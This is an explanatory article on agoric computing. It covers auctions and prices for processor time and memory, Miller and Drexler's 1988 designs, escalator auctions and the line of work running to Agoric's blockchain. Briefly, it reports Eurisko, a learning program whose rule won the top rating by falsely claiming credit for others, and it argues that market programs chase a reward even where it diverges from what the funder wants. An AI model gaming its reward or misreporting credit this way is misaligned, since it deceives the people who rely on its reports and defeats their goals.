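# Agoric computing: markets that allocate resources inside computer systems

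## Scarce processors, schedulers and prices

Agoric computing is the proposal that programs inside a computer system should buy processor time, memory and work at prices set by auctions or pricing rules. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler set out the idea in papers of 1988 and named it after the *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. Nearly all computers instead use a scheduler, which decides by rule which program gets which resource and when, without any payment. Economists have long compared economies that run on orders with economies that run on prices, and agoric computing applies that comparison to software. The idea is relevant to shared data centres, to AI agents that hire other agents and, more speculatively, to how a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might organise its own parts.

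### What a scheduler does

A simple processor runs one program at a time, so when several are ready, something has to choose which runs next. The Computer History Museum describes an early system for sharing a processor, which the Boston firm BBN demonstrated in 1962 on a PDP-1, a computer made by DEC. The machine copied one user's work to a magnetic drum, switched to another user, and copied the first user's work back when their turn came again.

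The simplest scheduling rule is first come, first served. *Scheduling*, a chapter of the Arpaci-Dusseau textbook *Operating Systems: Three Easy Pieces*, gives an example in which three ten-second jobs arrive together and finish after 10, 20 and 30 seconds, an average of 20. If the first job instead takes 100 seconds, the average rises to 110, because the two short jobs must wait for it. Running the shortest jobs first lowers the average to 50.

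Round robin gives every job a short slice of time in rotation. With three five-second jobs and one-second slices, the average wait before a job first runs is 1 second, compared with 5 if each job runs to completion in turn, but the average finishing time rises from 10 seconds to 14. Switching between jobs also takes processor time, roughly a tenth of it if a slice lasts 10 milliseconds and each switch takes 1.

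Under fixed priorities, an administrator ranks the jobs, and the highest-ranked job that is ready always runs. A low-ranked job may therefore wait forever, a problem called starvation. Lottery scheduling avoids this by drawing the next job at random, with better odds for jobs of greater weight. *Survivability through Market-Based Adaptivity*, by Eggleston, Jamin and colleagues, applied it to network traffic with bids as the weights, so even the lowest bidder got some service. With quotas, an operator limits how much each class of job may use, and low-level scheduling algorithms turn those limits into assignments of jobs to machines, as *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (posted 2025) describes.

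The textbook judges its scheduling rules by finishing time, response time and fairness, not by how much each job is worth at the moment. Suppose the 100-second job answers a waiting customer, while the two ten-second jobs tidy up old files. Shortest-first runs the customer's job last, yet still does well by the usual measure. *Tycoon*, a 2004 paper on a market-based system, lists the assumptions that schedulers without prices typically make about value: that all tasks matter equally, that tasks matter less the more they consume, or that an all-knowing administrator has set their importance. First come, first served and round robin treat all tasks alike, shortest-first favours small ones, and priorities and quotas rely on the administrator.

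*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* (Lai 2005) shows why the administrator's job is hard with the example of Alice and Bob, who share a machine. Alice has twice as many queries to process, so she gets a weight of 2 and Bob a weight of 1, which gives her two-thirds of the machine. This works until Alice's programs are doing garbage collection, which frees unused memory, and still get two-thirds of the machine while one of Bob's clients waits for an answer. Alice could temporarily lower her weight, but she gains nothing by it, and if users set their own weights, each has reason to ask for the maximum. An administrator could watch and adjust the weights, but this takes more time and leads to more errors as the number of users grows.

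Lai simulated one processor and ten users whose tasks had different values and deadlines. When users weighted their tasks honestly, total value stayed high as the load rose. When every user gave every task the top weight, total value stayed high under light load but fell to zero under saturation, because the processor used its time on tasks that missed their deadlines. Lai then gave each user one credit a second and based each task's share of the processor on what its owner spent on it. Total value returned to the level reached with honest weights. Lai calls the results preliminary. He also wrote the spending rule (more credits for valuable and urgent tasks) into the simulated users, so the runs do not test whether a shrewder user would profit by spending differently.

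### Prices and auctions

The opportunity cost of a slice of processor time is the value of the best use somebody else would have made of it. The price is what a program must give up to get the slice, and the budget is the money, real or internal to the system, that the program may spend. If the price equals the opportunity cost, a program that buys only what is worth the price to it won't buy the slice when another program has a better use for it.

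A fixed price matches demand only by luck, because demand changes. Lai points out that when no one will pay the fixed price, the processor sits idle even though someone could use it, and when several competing buyers will pay it, the price doesn't identify the one with the most valuable job. In an auction, the price changes with the bids. The highest bidder wins, and pays its own bid in a first-price auction or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

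Suppose three jobs compete for one slice of processor time, which is worth 5 to job A, 3 to job B and 1 to job C. Each submits a sealed bid equal to the slice's value to it. In a second-price auction, A wins and pays B's bid of 3, which leaves A 2 better off. The price equals the opportunity cost, because without A, B would have run and produced a value of 3.

A does best by bidding honestly, because A's bid determines whether A wins but the rival bids determine what A pays. If the slice is worth *v* to A and the highest rival bid is *h*, A gains *v* − *h* by winning and 0 by losing. A therefore wants to win when *h* is below *v* and lose when *h* is above it, and a bid of exactly *v* achieves this for every possible *h*.

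- A bid below *v* changes the result only if *h* lies between the bid and *v*, and then the bidder misses a profitable slice. If A had bid 2, B would have won, and A would have forgone its gain of 2.
- A bid above *v* changes the result only if *h* lies between *v* and the bid, and then the bidder overpays. If B had bid 6, it would have won, paid 5 for a slice worth 3, and lost 2.

Economists call truthful bidding a dominant strategy here: no other bid ever does better, whatever the rivals do.

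In a first-price auction, A would gain nothing by bidding honestly, because it would pay 5 for something worth 5. It should bid just over 3, but that requires guessing B's bid, and if A guesses too low, the slice goes to B, which produces less with it. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, a system that sold idle time on networked workstations, and chose sealed second-price auctions because they give bidders an incentive to bid their true values. They add that the resulting prices resemble those of an open auction in which bidders keep raising the high bid by a little. One round of sealed bids thus replaces many rounds of outbidding, which matters when the item for sale is a short slice of time.

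The proof covers a single slice and a bidder with other uses for its money. It does not cover a job that needs twenty slices before it produces anything, or a bidder whose budget expires on Friday and who may as well bid all of it that afternoon.

### Knowledge that no one holds

Whoever ran the auction did not need to know why the slice was worth 5 to A. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, based an argument against central planning on this feature of prices. Hayek wrote that if one mind had all the facts about resources, preferences and techniques, finding the best allocation would be a matter of pure logic, but no mind has them all. Much useful knowledge concerns passing circumstances, such as a half-idle machine or a ship with an empty hold, and is lost when officials combine it into statistics. So the person on the spot has to decide, but that person knows little about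 conditions elsewhere and needs some summary of how scarce things have become there.

Hayek used tin as an example of how prices coordinate people. If a new use for tin appears or a source of supply fails, its price rises. Users of tin then cut back and turn to substitutes, whose prices also change, and almost none of the people who adjust need to know the original cause. Hayek did not claim that this adjustment is ever perfect, and he thought it worked less well as prices became more rigid.

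On a single computer, the scheduler already has a full record of which programs are waiting. But according to the chapter on scheduling, it usually has very little information about how long a job will run, and it has none about what the result is worth to the person who wants it. Across a network, a central scheduler would have even less information. Waldspurger and colleagues argue that the data sit on many machines and change too quickly for a central controller to collect.

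Ygge and Akkermans (1999, posted 2011), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, tested a claim of this kind in a simulated building where 100 offices share one supply of cold air. Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater had reported that a market among the offices beat conventional controllers, each of which used data only from its own room. Ygge and Akkermans confirmed the result and found that the market did better because its agents had information about the whole building before the auction began. A conventional controller with the same kind of global data did much better than the market. Ygge and Akkermans then designed another market, in which each office reports how much it would buy at various prices and an auctioneer looks for the price at which supply meets demand. It performed as well as the controller with global data, though each office used only its own data. This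 is good evidence for Hayek's claim that prices require little information, but it doesn't show that a market outperforms a central controller that already has the data, which can be collected fairly easily from 100 thermometers.

### Early markets in computer time

In 1968 Ivan Sutherland published an account of an auction for time on a PDP-1 that one person used at a time. Waldspurger and colleagues call it a manual futures market, because users bought blocks of time in advance and no program handled the bidding. Users received different amounts of money according to the importance of their projects, and the price moved with demand. Ygge and Akkermans relay the report that users learned to bid properly over time. The auction also avoided the regular swings in use that monthly allotments tend to produce.

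Other papers of the late 1960s proposed automatic pricing for time-shared machines. The title of Nielsen (1970), *The allocation of computer resources: is pricing the answer?*, suggests that the matter was still unsettled. A 1973 draft, *Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services*, said that too few directors of computer centres realised they were operating in a marketplace.

This work later faded, and Shneidman, Ng and colleagues gave two reasons in their 2005 paper *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*. The schemes were complex for the benefit they brought, and a single organisation usually controlled the machine, with users who mostly cooperated. If a colleague will stop a long job when asked, a price adds little besides bookkeeping. The economist Ronald Coase had similarly argued that firms exist because using markets is costly.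 Researchers went back to keeping machines busy through clever scheduling. Shneidman and colleagues expected the case for markets to return on systems that many self-interested parties own and use together, but warned that people may still accept first come, first served if bidding is a nuisance.

### Four arrangements

Two designs lie between plain command and a full market, and people on both sides of the argument tend to mistake them for one or the other. The auction among A, B and C shows where the four designs differ. In each, "the centre" means whoever sets the goals and rules of the whole system, such as an operator or a company.

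1. A scheduler that commands. The centre writes a rule and the scheduler applies it. Under first come, first served, C gets the slice if C arrived first. There are no prices and no budgets, and a user who dislikes the outcome has to persuade the centre to change the rule.

2. A central program that computes shadow prices. A shadow price is the gain in the system's total value from one more unit of a resource. With one slice the three jobs produce 5, and with two they would produce 5 + 3 = 8, so the shadow price of a slice is 3, the same figure as in the auction. Nobody pays it. The program uses it as a threshold and turns away any job worth less. Hayek himself granted that a "single controlling mind" with all the data would need such numbers, because it could not rework the entire plan at every small change. The weak point is where the values come from, since the owner of a job who pays nothing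 has every reason to exaggerate.

3. Programs that bid with budgets the centre grants. A pays 3 in an internal currency, and the money goes back to the centre that issued it. The centre no longer picks the winner of each slice, but it decides how much each program has to bid with. Lai calls this an open-loop economy and suggests it for employees who share their company's machines. The operator may also set a reserve price, the least it will accept, as in the planet-wide clusters, where the reserve depends on how heavily each pool of machines is in use. Such currencies need looking after. Shneidman and colleagues note that heavy users run out, that hoarders take money out of circulation, and that a starting credit for every new user causes inflation.

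4. Programs that own resources and keep what they earn. A's 3 goes to whichever program owns the processor, and that program may save it or spend it on something else. In what Lai calls a closed-loop economy, where users supply resources as well as consume them, a rising price rewards suppliers for adding capacity, and the extra capacity eventually brings the price down. Miller and Drexler's 1988 papers, *Markets and Computation* and *Incentive Engineering*, describe systems of this kind, down to an auction for each slice of processor time. The centre can still write the rules of trade and choose who owns what at the start, but it has no standing power to top up one program's money or to take back another's.

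## Agoric open systems: programs that own resources and charge each other

Miller and Drexler designed protection before prices, because a program can keep its earnings only if no other program can take them. *Markets and Computation* defines an agoric system as software that uses market mechanisms, built on foundations that let objects encapsulate and communicate information, access and resources. An object here is any self-contained piece of running software, from a small routine to a whole database. An object encapsulates something by keeping other objects from reading, altering or spending it without permission, and communicates it by deliberately handing it over.

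### Information, access and resources

Programmers had already learned to encapsulate information. In early large programs, any part could change data that another part relied on, which caused bugs. Object-oriented programming puts each piece of data under the control of one object, and other objects can access the data only by sending that object messages.

Access is the ability to send messages to a particular object. Under capability security, a form of protection that some operating systems already used, object A can get access to object B in only three ways:

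1. A has had it from the start, because A's creator had it and built it in.
2. A receives it in a message from an object that already has it.
3. A creates B.

Suppose a user installs a game on a machine that also holds an object representing her bank account. The game cannot send the account a message, even if it guesses the account's number, because nobody with access to the account has passed that access on. The account object can therefore be very simple and act on any message it receives, because only objects that somebody chose to trust can send it one. Without this restriction on access, every object would have to check the origin of every message, which Miller and Drexler thought would be too much overhead for small objects. They add that the restriction has to hold at the lowest level of the system. A secure language running on top of an insecure one protects the programs inside it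 from each other, but a program written directly in the insecure language can bypass those protections.

Programming languages had neglected resources, such as a block of memory or a slice of processor time. Under round-robin scheduling, programs take turns on a processor, so two programs, A and B, each get half. If B then starts eight copies of itself, ten programs take turns, and A's share falls to a tenth. If A owned half of the slices, B and its copies would have to share the other half, or B would have to buy some of A's slices.

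Hayek had defended property on similar grounds. In an interview published by Agoric, a company he later co-founded, Miller recalls explaining object-oriented programming to Drexler, who replied that it sounded like Hayek on property rights. In Hayek's account, people make plans without knowing each other's, and those plans conflict less if each person has exclusive control of some things. Encapsulation similarly reduces conflicts between programmers who have never met, because each can rely on the data inside their own object, whatever code the others write.

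A computer system can make theft impossible, whereas courts catch and punish only some thieves. Miller and Drexler (1988) wrote in *Comparative Ecology* that a program in such a system could no more steal than a person could travel faster than light. They thought fraud, monopoly, slumps and a shortage of public goods could still occur. Fraud is harder to prevent than theft because detecting it requires understanding what the seller promised, while a simple local rule can establish who owns a block of memory. The only rule against fraud that they thought a system could build in was a ban on using another object's trademark.

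### Following one payment

Suppose a user pays a travel-planning object 10 units for an itinerary. The planner pays a map object 5 for a route, pays the machine's owner 3 for the processor time it uses, and keeps 2 as a royalty for its author. The map object pays the machine's owner 4 and keeps 1 for its author. Of the user's 10 units, the machine's owner receives 7 and the two authors receive 3 between them.

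Each object only needs to check that its price exceeds what it pays for its inputs. The planner sells for 10 and spends 8, and the map object sells for 5 and spends 4. If other jobs bid up the price of processor time until a route costs 6 to produce, the map object has to raise its price or stop selling, and the planner has to adjust in turn, like the users of Hayek's tin.

Programmers would not have to write all this bookkeeping themselves. In *Incentive Engineering*, the object that asks for a service is the client and the object that provides it is the consultant. The client includes access to an expense account with each request. The consultant pays for its processor time from that account and passes the account along with any requests it makes. A client that has to limit its spending can open a new account with a fixed sum, but the work may stop halfway if the money runs out. A client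 that has to know what a service costs can send a "shadow account", which forwards every charge to the real account and keeps a running total.

If one person owns the machine and every object on it, the 10 comes back to her, though the machine has spent some of its time on accounts. She has learned that the map object accounts for 4 of the 7 units of machine cost, so she, or a program acting for her, can see where a better algorithm would save most. Miller and Drexler took care to distinguish this from the old time-sharing systems, on which people had to beg for computer money to edit a document. They wanted to charge objects, not the owner of a personal computer.

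They also looked for ways to reduce the overhead of accounting. One is to charge at random. For example, at random moments averaging 100 milliseconds apart, the machine could bill whichever program is running for 100 milliseconds. A program that uses 30% of the processor gets about 30% of the bills, so it pays the right amount on average, and most time slices need no record. Another way, which they credit to Terry Stanley, is to keep only rough statistics by day and replay the day's work with full accounting at night, when processor time is cheap. The objects then use the simulated prices to choose better methods for the next day. With a single owner and a nightly replay, the design is close to a planner that computes shadow prices, except that the objects still choose how to respond.

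### Banks, agents and reputations

Inside one machine, the underlying system can issue an official currency. Between machines that distrust each other, Miller and Drexler knew of no secure way to pay without a third machine that both sides trust, so they adopted banks as the general model. Suppose objects A and B have accounts at a bank. A tells the bank to move 5 units of currency to B, the bank confirms to B that the transfer happened, and B does the work. Each confirmation costs a little, which gives A and B a reason to build up enough trust to check less often. Different banks would issue different currencies with exchange rates between them, an idea that Miller traces to Hayek's case for competing private monies. In the interview, Miller says that the 1988 papers assumed secure electronic money without exploring how to achieve it.

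A second difficulty is that most objects are too simple to bargain. Miller and Drexler had some evidence that trading takes little skill. In laboratory markets that the economist Vernon Smith described, people who saw only bids and acceptances, and knew no economics, quickly reached the prices that theory predicts. Spencer Star ran similar markets among programs with simple decision procedures and got comparable efficiency. But these traders dealt in one standard good, and choosing among services of uncertain quality is harder. For that task, Miller and Drexler proposed business agents, specialised objects that make market decisions for simpler ones.

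Their main example is the lookup table, which stores values under keys. Different kinds of table are faster for different uses, and programmers usually choose one when they write the code. In an agoric system, the program would instead request a table from a lookup-table agent. The agent could supply a trial table that records how the program uses it, then switch to a better kind without any change to the program. If somebody invents a new kind of table, its seller can pay agents to test it, and programs written years earlier begin to use it. But the program also has to choose an agent, and then perhaps an agent that chooses agents. Miller and Drexler end this regress by giving each object a fixed choice at the start and letting competition eliminate the objects that start with bad ones.

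Agents would also have to judge reputations. Blacklists fail when cheats can easily change their names, so Miller and Drexler expected computational markets to rely on good reputations, which only require that nobody can take over another's name. A newcomer could post a bond that it forfeits if its work is bad, provided both sides trust someone to hold the money and judge the work. Rating services could buy from sellers anonymously, as restaurant critics do, and sell their findings. Because any customer might be a critic, sellers would have a reason to serve them all well.

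### Renting memory

The most detailed part of the 1988 design concerns memory. An ordinary garbage collector starts from the programs in use, follows every reference from object to object, keeps whatever it reaches and frees the rest. It doesn't consider whether an object is worth the space. *Incentive Engineering* replaces this test with rent:

1. Landlords, which are objects that own memory, rent it out in blocks. Each would-be tenant states how much space it needs and what it will pay per unit of memory and time.

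2. The landlord fills free space from the highest bid downwards until it meets a bid too large for what is left. That bid sets the rent for every tenant in the next period. If 250 kilobytes are free and three objects each bid for 100 at prices of 6, 5 and 4, the first two get their space, the third doesn't fit, and everyone pays 4. As in a second-price auction, the bid that just fails sets the price.

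3. Tenants pay in advance. An object in frequent use can cover its rent from the fees for its services. An object that others rely on but seldom use, such as a plan for coping with an asteroid impact, charges its clients retainer fees for staying available.

4. If an object cannot pay, the landlord evicts it and rents the space to another bidder. An object to which nothing refers has no one to charge, so it eventually runs out of money.

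A tenant also tells the landlord the rent at which it would prefer to leave. When a high new bid arrives, the landlord asks the tenants who named the lowest rents to leave or name a higher one. To limit wasted space, no object may request more than about 1% of the memory at a time. On a machine with ten megabytes, the largest request is then about 100 kilobytes, and the landlord leaves at most that much empty as long as demand exceeds supply.

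Rent solves a problem that a garbage collector working on one machine can't. Suppose object A on one company's machine refers to B on a second company's machine, B refers to C on a third company's machine, and C refers back to A, but nobody uses any of them. Each machine keeps its object because an object on another machine refers to it. The companies could move all three objects onto one machine, where a collector could detect the loop, but then a company would have to reveal its object's contents to a firm it doesn't trust.

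If each of the three has 10 in cash and pays 2 in rent per period, the loop loses 6 every period, whatever retainer fees they charge each other. After five periods the 30 is gone and the landlords evict all three. No company has to look inside another's object or even know that the loop exists. Miller and Drexler based this on a conservation law. Objects cannot create currency, so a group of them can gain money only from somebody outside the group. They thought the same law would have cured a fault in Eurisko, a learning program in which one rule gained the highest rating by falsely claiming credit for other rules.

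Loops that are still in use cause a different problem. Suppose every object asks its clients for 10% more than it spent last time, to build up a reserve. In a loop of three, each object's request becomes the next one's expense, so the amount requested grows by about a third on every circuit. Miller and Drexler proposed circulating cost estimates separately from the money, but conceded that objects in loops would still report biased figures.

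Miller and Drexler also acknowledged a more serious risk, that a landlord may evict an object a paying user still depends on. An object that can't cover its rent from ordinary retainers sends an alert to its clients, which pass it on to their own clients until it reaches one with enough money. If the chain is long, the landlord may evict the object before the alert gets that far. An ordinary garbage collector never frees an object that a running program can still reach. Miller and Drexler could guarantee this only by assuming that alerts take negligible time compared with a rent period. Early eviction matters much less if it only moves the object to disk or deletes one of several copies.

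### Threshold pointers and free riders

A reference from one object to another is also called a pointer. Programmers already distinguished strong pointers, which always keep an object in memory, from weak pointers, which allow access only as long as the object happens to survive. Rent makes possible an intermediate kind, the threshold pointer, with which a client pays for access up to a limit. The limits add up, so if three clients will each pay up to 2, the object stays in memory at a rent of 5 but is removed at a rent of 7.

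Each client is better off if the others pay the rent. Suppose the rent is 6 and the object divides it equally among three clients, so each pays 2. Two of them could reach the object through a middleman and appear as a single client. The object would then charge the middleman 3 and the third client 3. The pair would save 1 between them, and the third client would pay 1 more.

Miller and Drexler's answer, the dividend algorithm, treats a retainer as an investment. Whoever later uses the object pays a surcharge, which the object divides among the clients that paid retainers, in proportion to what they paid. If one client has paid the whole 6 and another then uses the object, a surcharge of 6 repays the first client. If there was only an even chance that anyone would use it, the surcharge has to be 12 for the first client to break even on average.

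The surcharge therefore depends on a forecast of future use. Clients are best placed to make this forecast, but they also have reasons to falsify it. If all clients share the retainers equally, heavy users gain by predicting enormous use, which lowers the surcharge, and light users gain by predicting none, which raises their dividends. Miller and Drexler designed the algorithm so that an accurate forecast is a client's best choice unless the client knows in which direction, and how far, the others are wrong. They admitted that small users might stay out because taking part costs more than it returns. The object that collects the surcharge could also embezzle it, so clients would need a reason to trust that object, such as knowing that it runs the same standard code as they do.

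This scheme has much more overhead than ordinary garbage collection. Miller and Drexler proposed it only for large objects, which could still use conventional methods internally. They left the smallest worthwhile size to be learned from experience. They published code for the alert procedure but noted that they had not run it.

### Caching and other choices

When memory and processor time both have prices, a program can compare them to decide whether to cache a result, which means storing it to avoid computing it again. The rule in *Markets and Computation* is to keep a result if storing it costs less than the rate of requests for it multiplied by the cost of recomputing it. Suppose requests arrive twice an hour and each recomputation costs 2, so recomputing costs 2 × 2 = 4 an hour. If memory for the result rents for 3 an hour, the program should keep it. If the rent rises to 5, the program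 should drop the result and recompute it when asked. If the price of processor time then doubles, recomputing costs 8 an hour and the result is worth storing again.

The rule leaves out the cost of making the decision, and its accuracy depends on the forecast of requests. A central memory manager that knew both prices could also apply it, but it would need the request rate and recomputing cost of every stored result on the machine. The object that owns a result is better placed to estimate these.

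Location works similarly. Fast main memory is like an expensive business district, and disk is like a cheap suburb with a long commute. An object should pay the higher rent for main memory only if its customers will pay enough extra for quick answers. Ordinary memory management moves data according to how recently or how often programs use it, without considering how much a quick answer is worth.

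Miller and Drexler used Enterprise, a system by Thomas Malone and colleagues, to show what a scheduler loses without prices. In Enterprise, machines bid for tasks by stating when they could finish, and no money changes hands. Suppose there are two machines, and the faster one has special hardware for numerical work. A high-priority theorem prover and a lower-priority simulation of fluid flow would both run better on the faster machine, but the prover would gain little and the simulation a great deal. Enterprise gives the faster machine to the prover because its priority is higher, and priorities don't reflect how much each task would lose by giving way. With prices, the simulation could bid up the faster machine until the prover chose the cheaper, slower one, or, if the prover were already running, pay it to move.

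### Selling software by use

Miller and Drexler also meant the design to change how software was sold. In 1988 a user typically bought a copy, at the same price whether she ran it daily or once a year. Someone who built a small program out of five sophisticated ones would have to charge at least the sum of the five licence fees, even to a buyer who needed only one component. Miller and Drexler thought this a bigger obstacle to reusing software than any technical one. If programs instead charged for each use, the five components would collect small royalties whenever the combined program called on them. Occasional users could run software they could not afford to buy. Heavy users would skip some runs of little value because they had to pay for each one, but Miller and Drexler expected the gains to outweigh this loss.

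Charging by use fails if customers can copy the program. Miller and Drexler saw two ways to prevent this. The owner could keep the program on a guarded machine and sell only its answers over a network, as many online services now do. Or the customer could buy an "opaque box", a computer that erases its decryption key if it senses tampering. Encrypted programs could then move into the box, run there and pay their royalties through a bank branch inside it.

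### Intelligence without goals

Miller and Drexler argued that such a market could be intelligent without having any goals of its own. An intelligence test measures how well a person achieves goals set by the tester in the time allowed. By that measure, they thought, human society is more intelligent than any person in it, since no individual could match what even one industry, such as computing, achieves. Yet the people in an industry pursue many different ends, and the system as a whole typically has none. They concluded that intelligence is separate from individuality, consciousness and will.

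*Comparative Ecology* makes the point with a thought experiment. Imagine a box with a window through which someone passes in problems and rewards. A box of algae and fish solves very few problems, a box holding a clever person solves more, and a box holding an industrial civilisation solves vastly more. The people outside use money to set the goals. Programs inside pay for storage and processor time, and whoever collects these payments can spend them on whatever results they choose to reward. Programs that deliver such results grow richer and spread. The funder judges only the end product, while programs inside that act as investors decide which intermediate steps are worth paying for.

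The argument depends heavily on its definition of intelligence. If intelligence means achieving goals that somebody else sets, a well-funded market is intelligent almost automatically. The claim that the market as a whole has no goals is weaker, because the same paper holds that evolution favours programs that act as if they sought profit, whether or not they represent that motive internally. Programs would have this tendency whoever funded them. If the reward is a poor measure of what the funder wants, the market will become very good at earning the reward, even when that doesn't give the funder what they want.

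### Why no such system existed in 1988

Miller and Drexler gave three reasons why no one had already built something so promising. Programmers had felt no urgent need, because better tools kept extending what one person, or a few people who trusted each other, could build. In small systems, the overhead of accounts and negotiation outweighed the benefits. And the large research networks served universities and governments, where people who wrote useful software earned reputation instead of money. Miller and Drexler expected the first two reasons to weaken as systems grew, and reported finding no obstacle to building computational markets.

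Miller's later experience suggests that growth alone does not create a need for markets. In the interview he says that users of Google's data centres, where he had worked, set the priority and urgency of their own jobs, which he describes as a simple analogue of prices. Users could have exaggerated, as they did in Lai's simulation, where everyone claimed the top weight. Miller says that a company can live with such imperfect signals because it decides who may join and can deal with abuse in other ways. Google's data centres were far larger than anything in 1988, but their users worked for one employer. This fits the prediction by Shneidman and colleagues that the case for markets would return on systems shared by self-interested parties.

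### From the E language to smart contracts

Much of the work that followed dealt with protection and left the pricing of resources for later. In the 1990s Miller developed E, a programming language that extended capability security to objects on different machines, with encryption protecting their messages. American export controls restricted cryptography at the time, so the team distributed E from the United States without its encryption, and Tyler Close, a Canadian living in Anguilla, rebuilt the missing part there. Agoric lists the later papers in this line, including one that applied capability security to financial instruments, alongside those of 1988. From 2007 Miller sat on the committee that sets the standard for JavaScript, the main language of web pages, and worked on a version that lets programmers run a stranger's code while choosing what it can access.

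Blockchains supplied the money that the 1988 papers had assumed. In a blockchain, many machines whose owners don't trust each other run the same programs and agree on the results. Miller describes this as building a computer out of agreement instead of hardware. A blockchain can keep accounts without a bank whose machine everyone trusts. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold assets and enforce the terms of a deal. According to IQ.wiki, Miller, Dean Tribble, Bill Tulloh and Brian Warner founded Agoric in 2018 to make such contracts safer to write. Their system treats a place in a continuing contract as property. If a user buys an option to purchase something later, the option is an object she can sell or use in another contract that the first contract's author never anticipated.

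Smart-contract platforms also charge for computation. Ethereum, the best known, prices each step in units called gas. Miller says a public system needs such a charge more to avoid terrible allocations than to find the best one. Strangers can submit any program they like, and nobody can discipline them as an employer would. His company planned to schedule its own blockchain with the processor auction from the 1988 papers.

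Liu, Sonnino and colleagues (2026) report in *Remora* that current blockchains can agree on the sequence of 200,000 to 300,000 transactions a second but execute only about 10,000. They propose spreading execution over several machines, with a central dispatcher deciding which machine runs what. Outsiders can pay to use such a platform, but an ordinary scheduler assigns the work inside each participant's system. This fits the 1988 prediction that computational markets would consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

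The company has moved towards finance. Agoric's *2025/2026 Roadmap Update posted* presents a service for running applications across several blockchains, and a first application, Ymax, for managing investments on them. Neither is a market in memory or processor time. Agoric's *Public Comment Request* states that the company's stable token, one of two currencies in its original plan, closed in July 2025. Valopers, a third-party dashboard, shows about one transaction every 140 seconds on Agoric's blockchain (0.04 transactions per block, with a block every 5.61 seconds). The reading's date is uncertain, and low activity on one blockchain is weak evidence against a design that it implements only in part.

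Programs that hold and spend money now exist outside Agoric's system. Hong, in *Will the biggest user of stablecoins be agentic AI?*, reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has released a tool that lets AI models make payments for customers, when previously they could only recommend purchases. Trade between such programs seems to be small. ASPERN's *Six risks, banded*, a page of running counts that nobody appears to have checked independently, lists about 1.6 million AI agent registrations under one blockchain standard and about $1.0 million in total payments between agents.

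Miller and Drexler's 1988 plan for reputations required only that nobody could steal another's name. Blockchain addresses meet that condition, but one person can still open many addresses and praise their own agent from each. In the same counts, ten addresses wrote 38% of all the ratings of agents, and 133,949 of the 151,959 rated agents had a single rater. The ten addresses may have been used for such self-praise, but they may equally belong to honest rating services of the kind that Miller and Drexler expected, and the counts alone do not show which.

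## Auctioning processor time

A program needs processor time to submit a bid, so an auction for processor time has to handle programs that cannot bid because they are not running. The example with jobs A, B and C left out this problem, which *Incentive Engineering* compares to selling wake-up pills to people who are asleep.

### The sleeping bidder

Suppose program Z leaves a bid of 3 for a slice of processor time and stops running. If other programs keep bidding 5, Z never runs again. Running might be worth 6 to Z, but Z cannot raise its bid unless it is running.

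Most familiar auctions are unsuitable for selling processor time because bidders must be running to take part, and a program waiting for the processor is not. In an English auction bidders call out rising bids, in a Dutch auction the seller lowers the price until somebody accepts, and in a double auction buyers and sellers adjust their offers towards each other. Miller and Drexler chose sealed bids because a program can leave its bid and stop, but a low bid then stays low, so the program may never run. Under first come, first served, every program gets a turn, but an urgent program can't get one sooner. Miller and Drexler wanted urgent programs to be able to pay to go first, while every program that could pay would still run eventually.

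### Bids that rise while the bidder waits

Their solution, the escalator auction, raises a waiting program's bid automatically. They picture an auction house full of escalators that move at different speeds. A program steps on at some height and rises without doing anything further. The procedure has six steps:

1. The program picks an initial bid, *b*, and an escalator with a fixed rate, *r*, in units of currency per slice. It gives the auction house the bid, access to an expense account, and its own suspended process, which the house can restart later.

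2. The house immediately withdraws enough from the account to cover the cost of handling the bid.

3. If the program entered at time *t*₀, its bid at time *t* is *b* + *r*(*t* − *t*₀).

4. At the start of each slice, the house finds the highest bid and runs that program.

5. The winner pays the second-highest bid, as in any second-price auction.

6. If the winner's account cannot cover its own bid, the program does not run. The house enters a new bid for it, equal to whatever the account holds, on a stationary escalator where bids never rise.

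The bookkeeping takes little processor time. The auction house records each bid as if it had started from zero at an earlier time, so a bid that enters at 10 on an escalator rising by 2 per time slice is recorded as having entered at 0 five slices ago. All the bids on an escalator rise at the same speed, so their order never changes, and the auction house only compares the highest bid on each escalator, plus the one behind the winner. The time needed to choose a winner is proportional to the number of escalators, regardless of how many programs are waiting.

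Another rule caps the initial bid. Without it, rich programs could keep entering above Z indefinitely. If the cap is 20, Z's bid passes 20 after a known time, and after that no new bid can enter above it. If Z is on the fastest escalator, no later bid can catch up with it, so Z waits only for the programs already ahead of it. Miller and Drexler thought the cap was necessary only where many programs ignore prices. They expected the price to stay within bounds where programs respond to prices and owners can add processors, so that any rising bid would eventually win.

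By default, a program's bid starts at zero on the fastest escalator. If every program uses the default, all bids rise at the same speed, and the program that has waited longest has the highest bid. It runs, then bids zero again and goes to the back of the line, so the result is round-robin scheduling. Programmers could therefore ignore the market until they had a reason to use it. A program with less urgent work could use a slower escalator, and one whose work is worth only a fixed sum could bid that sum on the stationary escalator. A program can also delay its turn by starting below zero. A bid that starts at −10 and rises by 2 per time slice cannot win for at least five slices.

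### An example with two bidders

Suppose A bids 20 for every slice, while B's bid starts at 0 and rises by 2 each slice. Bids are capped at 20, and ties go to A.

| Slice | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | A | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | A | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 18 | A | 18 |
| 11 | 20 | 20 | A | 20 |
| 12 | 20 | 22 | B | 20 |

A pays whatever B's bid has reached, so its price climbs from 0 to 20. Its eleven slices cost 110, or 10 each on average. B outbids A in slice 12 and pays A's bid of 20. If B then enters again at 0, the cycle repeats, and B gets one slice in twelve. *Incentive Engineering* estimates that a program that keeps returning at zero gets a share of about *r*/*P* when the price is steady at *P*. B always faces a price of 20, so the estimate is 2/20, or one slice in ten. B's actual share is a little lower because B loses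 the tie and starts again from zero after its own slice.

The example also shows a weakness if B's account holds only 5. The house checks the account only when B's bid reaches the top, so A still pays prices of up to 20 before the house finds that B cannot pay and moves it to the stationary escalator. Miller and Drexler wanted to prevent any program from forcing a high price on a competitor while avoiding that price itself. Here B pays only the handling charge, though it also loses its place in line.

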